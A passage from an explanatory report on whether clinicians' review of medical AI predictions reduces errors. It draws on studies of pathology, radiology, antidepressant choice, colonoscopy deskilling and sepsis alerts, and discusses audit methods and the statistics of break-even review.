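The pathologists reached the right answer in 26 of the 120 readings where the model's prediction was wrong, or about 22%. They reached a wrong answer in 344 of the 5,144 readings where the prediction was right, or 6.7%. For review to do better than the model alone, they had to make fewer than 26 such errors, or about 0.5%. The model alone was right 97.7% of the time, the pathologists with the model 91.7%, and the pathologists without it 83.2%. The model therefore made the pathologists more accurate, but their review made the results less accurate than the model's alone. Even the most accurate pathologist reached only 96.5% with the model's help.

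In 324 of the 344 spoiled readings, the pathologist had also got the case wrong without the model, so the main problem was that pathologists did not accept good advice. The 94 uncorrected errors overstate the damage done by wrong advice. Pathologists adopted the model's wrong diagnosis in 93 readings, but without the model they had been wrong in 81 of those and right in only 12.

The result may not hold elsewhere. The pathologists worked at a hospital that had supplied much of the model's development data, and the study left out cases where nobody could establish a definite diagnosis. In separate tests on surgical specimens from two other hospitals, the model's AUROC for telling lung cancers from tumours that had spread to the lung was 0.09 and 0.12 lower. Reviewers have more errors to correct when a model is less accurate. However, if pathologists corrected wrong predictions and changed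 right ones to wrong at the same rates as in Guangzhou, the model would have to be wrong in about 24% of cases before their review removed as many errors as it introduced.

The study also concerns diagnosis, so its results may not apply to forecasts, which are harder for a reviewer to check.

### When misses and false alarms have different costs

The condition above counts all errors equally, but missing a suicidal crisis is usually worse than making an unnecessary telephone call. If a missed case costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, review helps when

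*M* × (missed cases found − true flags dismissed) + *F* × (false flags cancelled − false flags added) > 0

The Birmingham example had 10,000 weekly scores, with 232 true flags, 1,440 false flags and 168 missed crises. Suppose a reviewer who sees only the flags dismisses half of the false ones and a fifth of the true ones. This removes 720 false flags and adds 46 missed crises. Total errors fall from 1,608 to 934, but the review does more harm than good if a missed crisis is more than about 16 times as bad as a false flag (720 ÷ 46).

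A service that has chosen its threshold on medical grounds has already put a figure on this ratio. A 10% threshold treats one missed case as being as bad as nine false alarms, and a 5% threshold treats it as being as bad as 19. Net benefit, a standard measure that Guo and colleagues also use, builds in this ratio:

net benefit = (true flags − false flags × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)) ÷ number of patients

Here *t* is the threshold probability. The table shows the result multiplied by 10,000, which is the equivalent number of true flags with no false ones.

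| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 232 | 186 |
| False flags | 1,440 | 720 |
| Net benefit if a miss equals 9 false alarms | 72 | 106 |
| Net benefit if a miss equals 19 false alarms | 156 | 148 |

The same decisions by the same reviewer help in a service with the lower ratio but do harm in one with the higher ratio. Neither figure includes the staff time for the 1,672 reviews.

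### Why one outcome cannot show that a forecast was wrong

As Ruth's case showed, a single outcome is very weak evidence against a 12% risk estimate. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that this kind of estimate describes how often the event occurs among people with the same recorded characteristics.

But every patient belongs to many such groups at once, so no patient has a single true risk. The same man might have a 5% risk when grouped with other 50-year-olds who have had an earlier crisis, and a 20% risk when grouped only with those who have also stopped their medication.

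Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying the statistical method, the way of measuring tumours, the hospital that supplied the data and the sample of patients. They then applied every model to the same 100 patients. Even with 10,000 patients in each training set, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average. The models still performed well across the whole group, with an average AUROC above 0.9. With a 10% risk threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models gave a different recommendation from the majority for a given patient.

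When a reviewer would change a model's estimate from 12% to 25%, the gap may be no larger than the gap between two good models' estimates. To find out whose estimates are better, a hospital can record the reviewers' percentages next to the model's and compare both with the outcomes of several hundred patients.

The break-even condition still applies to forecasts if the hospital counts a flag as correct when the event follows. But some errors will then be due to chance, and no reviewer could have corrected them.

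### Testing review before launch

A hospital can estimate *c* and *w* before launch by asking clinicians to work through past cases with known outcomes. It should compare the clinician alone, the model alone, and the clinician with the model. A test that leaves out the model alone can easily mislead because it can't show whether clinicians improve on the model's predictions. In the lung study, such a test would have shown only that accuracy rose from 83.2% for clinicians alone to 91.7% for clinicians with the model.

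The test should use the clinicians who will do the reviewing, with their usual screens and time limits. They should see each record as it stood when the model made its prediction. Each clinician can read every case twice, several weeks apart, once with the model and once without it, in random order. If outcomes are easy to remember, having different clinicians read the case under each condition is safer.

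The test has to include enough cases that the model got wrong. At the lung model's error rate, a random sample would need about 2,200 cases to include 50 errors. A smaller test can mix 50 known errors with several hundred correct outputs and measure *c* and *w* separately. The hospital can then put the model's real error rate into the condition. However, this kind of test probably overestimates *c*, because reviewers who keep finding errors may become more alert, and AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if a model rarely errs.

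#### How precise the result will be

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 errors, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. If they caught 60% of 200 errors, the interval would run from about 53% to 67%.

Even the wider interval may be enough for a decision. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer who catches 46% of errors adds as many errors as they remove when they spoil 5.1% of right outputs. For a reviewer who catches 74%, that threshold is 8.2%. As long as the hospital has measured *w* well, it can conclude that review reduces errors if the team spoils 2% of right outputs and increases them if the team spoils 12%. If the team spoils 6%, the hospital needs more cases to decide.

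The test needs far more correct predictions when the model is very accurate. If reviewers change none of 600 correct predictions to wrong ones, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as about 0.5%, which was the break-even point in the lung study.

These calculations assume that each reading is independent. The lung study's 120 readings with a wrong prediction came from 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists. A case that is hard for one pathologist is likely to be hard for the others, so the study's estimate of *c* is less precise than one from 120 separate cases would be. A hospital would do better to find more cases before it recruits more reviewers.

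#### Trials with live decisions

Past cases cannot show how reviewers behave when their decisions have consequences. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for studying live decisions and applies it to bail hearings in Wisconsin. The researchers randomly selected the hearings at which a judge would see an algorithm's recommendation. The judge agreed with the algorithm somewhat more often after seeing its recommendation, but made no fewer errors. The algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have offended.

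A live decision can prevent researchers from observing the outcome they need to tell whether it was an error. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. Likewise, if a psychiatrist admits a patient, nobody learns what would have happened at home. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomly assigning which cases come with the algorithm's advice still makes it possible to estimate how much the advice changes the error rate. For the algorithm alone, they can calculate only a range.

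Reducing errors may not improve patients' health. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore favour a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers give randomly chosen clinicians access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. To test review itself, a hospital could give every team the model and randomly choose which teams review its outputs before acting. This design is ethical only if acting without review is safe, as it might be when the action is a friendly telephone call.

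### Auditing review in use

Once a model is in use, an audit depends on what the hospital has recorded. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard called MedLog, in which software creates a record every time a medical model runs. Each record identifies the model version, the user and the patient, and stores the inputs and outputs. Staff or software can later add the outcome and the user's feedback.

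A pilot in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, shows the value of such records. The unit used a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, and clinicians had reported frequent alarms just after admission. The log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, when doctors were already paying close attention, so the hospital stopped sending alarms during that hour. The log also showed that the predicted risk fell as a patient's most recent laboratory results aged, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Clinicians could not have seen this fault at the bedside.

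#### Override logs

To audit review, the hospital also needs to record the reviewer's decision, the reason for any override, the time spent and the care that followed. The override rate alone is of little use because it counts correct and mistaken overrides alike. In the lung study, pathologists overrode the model in 371 readings, or 7%, but only 26 of those overrides led to the right diagnosis.

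Auditors should examine the outputs that reviewers accepted as well as those they overrode, because the accepted ones include the errors they missed. For automated judges, which are AI systems that check the output of other clinical AI systems, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly recommends random and high-risk samples that include both accepted and rejected outputs.

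#### Patients without a flag

In the Birmingham example, an auditor who found ten missed crises in a random sample of 500 unflagged records could conclude only that there were between about 80 and 300 among all 8,328. The auditor can narrow this range by sampling more records from patients just below the threshold, where misses are more common, and weighting the results to correct for the extra sampling.

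If the record system reliably captures the outcome, as it does for emergency admissions, the hospital can count every unflagged patient who had that outcome. If someone has to read the notes to find it, as with suicide attempts that staff may not have reported, the hospital needs to check a sample of unflagged patients.

#### Calibration by group

For each group of patients, the auditor adds up the predicted risks and compares the total with the number of events. Suppose 400 patients from one ethnic group have an average predicted risk of 10%. The model predicts 40 events, and chance would usually produce between 28 and 52. If 60 occur, the model is probably underestimating this group's risk. The result is less certain for smaller groups, so small services may need to combine several years of data or work with other hospitals.

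The auditor should also compare *c* and *w* between groups, because reviewers may dismiss correct flags more often for some patients than for others.

#### Drift

Accuracy can change because the patients, records, model or reviewers have changed. Temporary conditions can also affect it. In a New York pilot of MedLog, a model that predicted whether patients would attend appointments became less accurate during severe weather.

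A hospital can rerun the model on a fixed set of old cases to check whether a software update has altered its outputs. It also needs recent cases to check whether the model still works for current patients. Reviewers need the same kind of monitoring. If *c* falls while the model's error rate stays the same, the cause may be a heavier workload, new staff or less careful checking.

### When care changes the outcome

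Auditing becomes much harder when a prediction leads to care that changes the outcome. As in the Birmingham example, a prevented crisis looks like a false alarm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same problem with models that predict hospital readmission.

The same effect can make good reviewers look bad. Suppose a reviewer accepts 800 of the 1,672 Birmingham flags and dismisses 872. Without extra care, 180 of the accepted patients (22.5%) and 52 of the dismissed patients (6%) would have had a crisis, so the reviewer has chosen well. Now suppose the extra care prevents three quarters of the crises among accepted patients, leaving 45 (5.6%). In the log, the crisis rate is now slightly higher among dismissed patients than accepted ones, as if the reviewer had chosen at random.

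A change in AUROC after launch is equally hard to interpret. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what such a change means in a simplified setting with two groups of patients, one treatment and no other changes.

| Who received treatment before the model | Who receives it now | If AUROC rises, the new policy was | If AUROC falls, the new policy was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients with a poor predicted outcome | Harmful | Beneficial |
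| Everyone | Patients with a poor predicted outcome | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Nobody | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Harmful | Beneficial |

A new crisis service usually fits the top row. If its visits work, the crisis rate among high-risk patients falls closer to the rate among low-risk patients, so the AUROC falls. A manager who judged the model by its AUROC might then withdraw a service that was preventing crises. The earlier radiotherapy example fits the bottom row. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

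Real services rarely fit the table exactly, because they usually treated some patients before the model arrived and change other things when they introduce it. The table is still a good reason to record who received care before launch. Comparing outcomes before and after launch can mislead, because a new clinic or a change in the patients could explain the difference.

#### Ways to recover the model's real accuracy

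*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) describes two ways to get unbiased data. A hospital can pause the intervention, but must then find other work for the staff who deliver it. Or it can run a randomised trial of the intervention and measure the model's accuracy in the control group, whose outcomes the intervention has not changed.

Because control groups are often small, a hospital may also use treated patients to compare two models. Chen and colleagues prove that simply averaging the results from the two groups can lead the hospital to choose the worse model. When care prevents an event, a correct flag is counted as a false alarm, so a model that is good at finding the patients whom care will help can lose the most correct flags. Chen and colleagues instead give more weight to treated patients who resemble those who would have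 had the event without treatment. In their experiments, this method chose the better model more reliably than using the control group alone.

In mental health care, withholding help from someone with a high score may be unethical, as the Birmingham researchers concluded. A trial is easier to justify when there isn't enough help for everyone. For example, a team that can make 25 extra visits and has 40 patients with similar scores could assign the visits by lottery, as long as staff can still act on urgent concerns about any patient.

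Another option is to compare patients just above and just below the threshold, who should be very similar apart from the extra care. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that hospitals update over time. The method generally needs more patients than a randomised trial, because only those near the threshold contribute, and it gives no direct evidence about patients with very high scores.

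### Whether reviewers lose skill

A reviewer who relies on a model for years may get worse at the task the model performs. This would lower *c* and leave patients less safe whenever the model failed. The best recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised,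 so a change in the patients or the season might explain part of the fall.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

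| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly from before AI to after it. The trial cannot rule out a modest decline, because some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. They had also gained more than a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a decline.

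Both studies may be right, because they measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital that plans to keep its model.

Both studies are about spotting polyps on a screen. Forecasting a psychiatric crisis is a different skill, and clinicians rarely get feedback on it as quickly. A service can monitor that skill by having reviewers record their own estimate for a random sample of patients before they see the AI's score. It will need to combine results from many reviewers, because the Polish study averaged only about 40 examinations per doctor in each period, which was too few to show which doctors had got worse.

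## Experiments in which clinicians were shown wrong predictions

Whether human review reduces errors depends partly on the share of a model's errors that reviewers correct, and hospitals rarely know that share in advance. Researchers have estimated it by mixing wrong predictions with correct ones and recording how clinicians respond. Most of these experiments are vignette studies, in which clinicians make decisions about written patient cases instead of live patients. The researchers choose the cases, so they know the right answers and can control how often the predictions are wrong.

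If clinicians get 60% of cases right after seeing wrong advice, the advice may have misled them, or the cases may be hard. Telling which requires a comparison group that decides without advice, and some well-known experiments don't have one.

### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment closest to mental health care, reported in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They tested 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 89% of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose a drug in 17 scenarios about invented patients with depression. Five scenarios came without advice. In the other twelve, the clinician saw a recommended drug, supposedly from a machine-learning model, at the top of a list of five options. The researchers had made up the recommendations, eight of them correct and four wrong.

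Five psychopharmacologists, with an average of 26 years in practice, had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A wrong recommendation was a drug these experts had rated poor. For example, the wrong recommendation for a patient with hypertensive heart disease was venlafaxine, which guidelines list as a less preferred option for such patients. A clinician's score was the average expert rating of the drugs they chose.

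| What the clinician saw | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 | 0.333 to 0.381 |
| Correct recommendation | 0.384 | 0.365 to 0.403 |
| Wrong recommendation | 0.299 | 0.275 to 0.322 |
| Wrong recommendation with a feature-based explanation | 0.262 | 0.214 to 0.310 |

Correct recommendations made no significant difference to clinicians' scores, while wrong ones lowered them by about a sixth. Scores were lowest, at 0.262, when a wrong recommendation came with a feature-based explanation, which listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to the recommendation. This was the only explanation type with a score significantly below the score without advice. But clinicians scored 0.298 when wrong recommendations came with no explanation, and the difference between 0.298 and 0.262 could be chance. The experiment is therefore good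 evidence that explanations did not protect clinicians from bad advice, but only weak evidence that feature-based explanations made things worse.

Clinicians lost far more by rejecting correct recommendations. Eight of the twelve recommendations were correct, so a clinician who accepted them all would have scored 0.667. With the recommendations, clinicians scored 0.356, almost the same as without them. Over the twelve recommendations, they lost about 4.9 points by departing from the correct ones and gained about 1.2 by departing from the wrong ones. The lung pathologists in the previous section made the same mistake on a smaller scale.

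The 0.667 is weak evidence of how accurate real models are, since the researchers decided how often theirs would be right. The clinicians' low scores partly reflect legitimate disagreement. Several antidepressants are usually reasonable for a given patient, so a psychiatrist who picks one that the experts rated "fair" has not made an error comparable to a radiologist missing a tumour.

Another result casts some doubt on the data. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, but those who said they were "extremely familiar" chose it only 5% of the time, close to the roughly 4% expected from picking at random among 24 drugs. The more familiar clinicians were also more confident, rated the recommendations as more useful, and scored lower. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media over two days and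 paid each one with a $20 gift card, so some may not have answered carefully. Careless answers would bring all the scores closer together and hide part of the effect of both good and bad advice.

### Explanations that should have given a biased model away

In 2023, JAMA published a larger experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each read nine vignettes with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. The first two vignettes had no AI input and set a baseline, the next six included a model's predictions, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

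Three of the six AI vignettes used a deliberately biased model, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). One such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanatory heatmap, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had most affected the prediction. When the model was biased, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density. The table shows how accuracy changed from the baseline of 73%.

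| | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model cut accuracy to 61.7% without heatmaps and 63.9% with them. Healthcare Dive reports that the difference was not statistically significant. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

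Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obviously misplaced heatmaps and stop relying on the model. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, she says clinicians have to understand what the explanation means. Only someone who knows how heatmaps work would take a bright patch over a bone as a sign of a broken model, and a busy hospital doctor could equally think the model had found something subtle. Radiologists might have done better, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might understand the explanations more easily.

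### Physicians with training in AI

Training might help if clinicians misread AI output because they don't understand it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

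The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in graded each answer on its list of possible diagnoses, its use of evidence and its proposed next steps.

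| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the fall among those who read a wrong recommendation may have been closer to 40 points.

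Physicians in the trial were still vulnerable to wrong predictions after 20 hours of training, which is more than most hospitals could give every reviewer. The trial does not show whether the training helped, because everyone in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than none. LUMS, Qazi's university, describes a separate trial of 58 physicians in which the average score was 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. The two trials are not directly comparable, but physicians who get good advice in half their cases and bad advice in the rest could still do better overall than physicians without AI.

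### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation?

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors lowered performance by inducing automation bias. Zwaan and colleagues reply that people make worse decisions when they receive false information from any source, so a lower score alone does not show that physicians defer to machines.

If the objection is right, the same wrong advice should do as much harm when clinicians think it came from a person as when they think it came from an AI system. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say* with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight cases from chest X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced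 radiologist.

The stated source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy. Under either label, both groups of physicians were roughly 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as often. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used only correct advice, found somewhat higher accuracy under the AI label, so the label may matter in some settings.

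Physicians and AI models often find the same cases hard, which is another reason to doubt that every shared error is a case of deference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) measured this overlap by running the AI in the background of some consultations without showing its suggestions. When the AI was wrong, physicians made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not. The difference of about 16 points was not statistically significant. Physicians would probably have made many of the 29 matching errors without seeing the AI's suggestion, so counting them all as automation bias would overstate the AI's influence.

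Zwaan and colleagues are therefore largely right that Qazi's trial does not isolate an effect specific to machines. But automation bias, as defined earlier, only requires that people follow automated advice against available evidence, not that they trust machines more than colleagues. Jabbour's experiment comes closer to meeting that definition. Clinicians without AI reached the right answer 73% of the time from the same kinds of evidence, so many of those the biased model misled could probably have done so too.

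If physicians give too much weight to any advice they read before making up their own minds, warning them about AI in particular will not help much. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague for an opinion after a first look at the case, whereas software may give its answer before they have looked. A wrong model also does more damage than a wrong colleague because it can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that the fluent, confident prose of language models makes people defer more, though the studies it reviews did not test this directly.

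### How radiologists combine a prediction with their own judgement

The planted errors in these experiments show how clinicians respond to bad advice, but not why they get so little from good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) examines this with a real model and its natural mistakes. In the study, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays of past patients. Depending on the case, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with the model's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings. The average opinion of five experienced chest specialists served as the right answer.

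The model had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its estimates with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. But radiologists who saw the model's probabilities were no more accurate on average than those who did not, and they took about 4% longer.

The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the model's, so they had not ignored it. Distrust doesn't seem to explain the result either, because only 16% said afterwards that they thought the model was inaccurate. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The clinical history, which the model never saw, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. They therefore had useful knowledge to add, but combined it badly with the prediction.

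#### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists with someone who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. In simplified form, their model is

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds before seeing it)

Odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In perfect reasoning, *b* and *d* both equal 1. The radiologists' *d* was 0.87, but their *b* was only 0.26, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by about 1.8 (10^0.26). Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

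Radiologists who give the AI's prediction too little weight benefit less from it, but this should not make their decisions worse, because their estimates still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The researchers instead attribute the harm to radiologists treating the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both are based largely on the same X-ray.

When the model in the experiment gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, while a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. For example, suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, decides it is only overlapping ribs, and puts the probability of disease at 5%. The model gives 35% based on the same shadow. If the model usually gives a much higher figure when disease is present, 35% may be reassuring. But a radiologist who treats it as a fresh second opinion will raise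 the estimate.

The study grouped readings by how this mistake would affect a radiologist who made it. Error, measured as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the right answer, averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

| Treating the AI's evidence as independent would move the estimate | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
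| In the right direction, but possibly too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| In the wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares of cases, almost exactly cancel out. A hospital that measured only the average effect would therefore conclude that its model made no difference, even if the model brought a large benefit in a quarter of cases and a smaller harm in most of the rest.

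A mental health nurse could easily make the same mistake with a crisis score that partly reflects the missed appointments she was already worried about.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its output. This conclusion supports designs such as selective prediction, in which the model withholds outputs likely to be wrong and leaves those decisions to the clinician. But it depends on the radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. They had seen only fifty practice examples with this model and had no chance to learn from months of feedback. The model dates from 2019, and a better one would strengthen the case for letting AI decide some cases alone.

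### Which errors reviewers catch

Reviewers catch some errors. In Gaube's experiment, 28% of the radiologists rejected both pieces of inaccurate advice and another 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times. The remaining 44% got one of the two right, so the radiologists were right about 50% of the time when the advice was inaccurate. The same calculation gives about 38% for physicians in internal and emergency medicine.

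Gaube and colleagues call radiologists who succeeded on both cases with inaccurate advice "critical" performers and those who failed on both "susceptible" performers. Two cases are too few to support that distinction. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of success on each case, 25% would succeed twice and 25% would fail twice, which is close to what the researchers observed. A hospital should not use a test this short to decide who is fit to review a model's output.

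The particular case made more difference. Physicians did well on one of the eight cases whether the advice was right or wrong. Wrong advice misled them most in two cases where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, areas of an X-ray that readers are known to overlook. People may therefore have the most trouble correcting a model on the cases where they need its help.

Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong predictions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

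| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that tested its reviewers only on cases the model got right would see little reason to prefer the experienced ones.

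*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. This 22.5-point gap is smaller than the gaps in the mammogram and chest X-ray experiments. The studies differ too much for a fair comparison, but they give no sign that clinicians are unusually easy to mislead about psychiatric and developmental diagnoses, even though no scan or blood test settles them.

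Clinicians sometimes doubt wrong advice but follow it anyway. In Gaube's experiment, physicians were less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong. A service could ask reviewers to mark uncertain decisions for a second opinion. But it could not rely on their doubts to catch errors, because in the antidepressant experiment clinicians were equally confident whether the recommendation was right, wrong or absent. They rated wrong recommendations only slightly less helpful than right ones, at 3.40 out of 5 against 3.52.

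#### How often can the advice be wrong?

Experiments that also measure clinicians' accuracy without the model can be used to estimate how often the model can be wrong before clinicians would be more accurate without it. If correct advice raises accuracy by *g* and wrong advice lowers it by *l*, the gains and losses cancel when the share of wrong advice is *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*).

| Experiment | Gain from good advice | Loss from bad advice | Break-even share of bad advice |
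|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants | 0.027 | 0.058 | 32% |
| Respiratory failure, prediction only | 2.9 points | 11.3 points | 20% |
| Respiratory failure, with heatmap | 4.4 points | 9.1 points | 33% |
| Radiography, all readers | 13.4 points | 4.8 points | 74% |
| Radiography, students only | 13.0 points | 9.6 points | 58% |

The radiography figures come from *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Participants in that study gave an answer before they saw any AI feedback and could then change it, which may be one reason bad advice did them less harm. The other thresholds are rough because the gain in the antidepressant experiment was not statistically significant, and the "good" advice in the respiratory experiment came from a model that was only reasonably accurate.

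Even so, all the thresholds are well above the error rates that hospitals would normally accept in a diagnostic model, so wrong advice is not in itself a reason to withhold a good model. The danger is greater when errors are concentrated in one group. A model that is wrong for 5% of patients overall but for half of those over 80 could help clinicians on average and still make them worse at treating patients over 80.

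The experiments described here suggest that reviewers can catch anywhere from about a fifth to a half of the model's errors, depending on the reviewer and the case, so no single figure summarises how often they do. Reviewers would have made some of the remaining errors without the model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them and also describes studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts or trusted the AI too little. It counts studies and does not pool their results.

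### Alerts on live wards

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning model for sepsis, provides some of the most detailed evidence on how clinicians respond to alerts on a ward, where they can examine the patient and their decisions have consequences. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters at five US hospitals over two years and produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. With most other systems, either users respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts or the hospital needs dedicated staff to handle them.

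Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated and left roughly 17,000 unconfirmed, so they were not approving everything the model flagged. These figures don't show how many of those 17,000 decisions were right, and no one deliberately inserted wrong predictions to check.

Henry and colleagues also interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at one of the hospitals. None fully understood how the model worked, and most did not think an explanation of a particular alert would change their decision. They said an alert might prompt them to consider another diagnosis but would not sway them. The vignette studies give reason to doubt such accounts, since clinicians in those studies shifted towards wrong advice, sometimes without becoming less confident.

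The design of TREWS probably helped the clinicians who reviewed its alerts. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert, so that clinicians had something to verify at the bedside. The delay makes each alert easier to check but gives up some of the early warning that hospitals want from such models. A model that predicts a psychiatric crisis four weeks ahead has no equivalent sign to wait for.

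#### Why faster confirmation may not have saved lives

A separate evaluation of TREWS found that patients were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours. Patients were not randomly assigned to early or late confirmation, and the two groups probably differed from the start, so this result does not show that prompt review saves lives.

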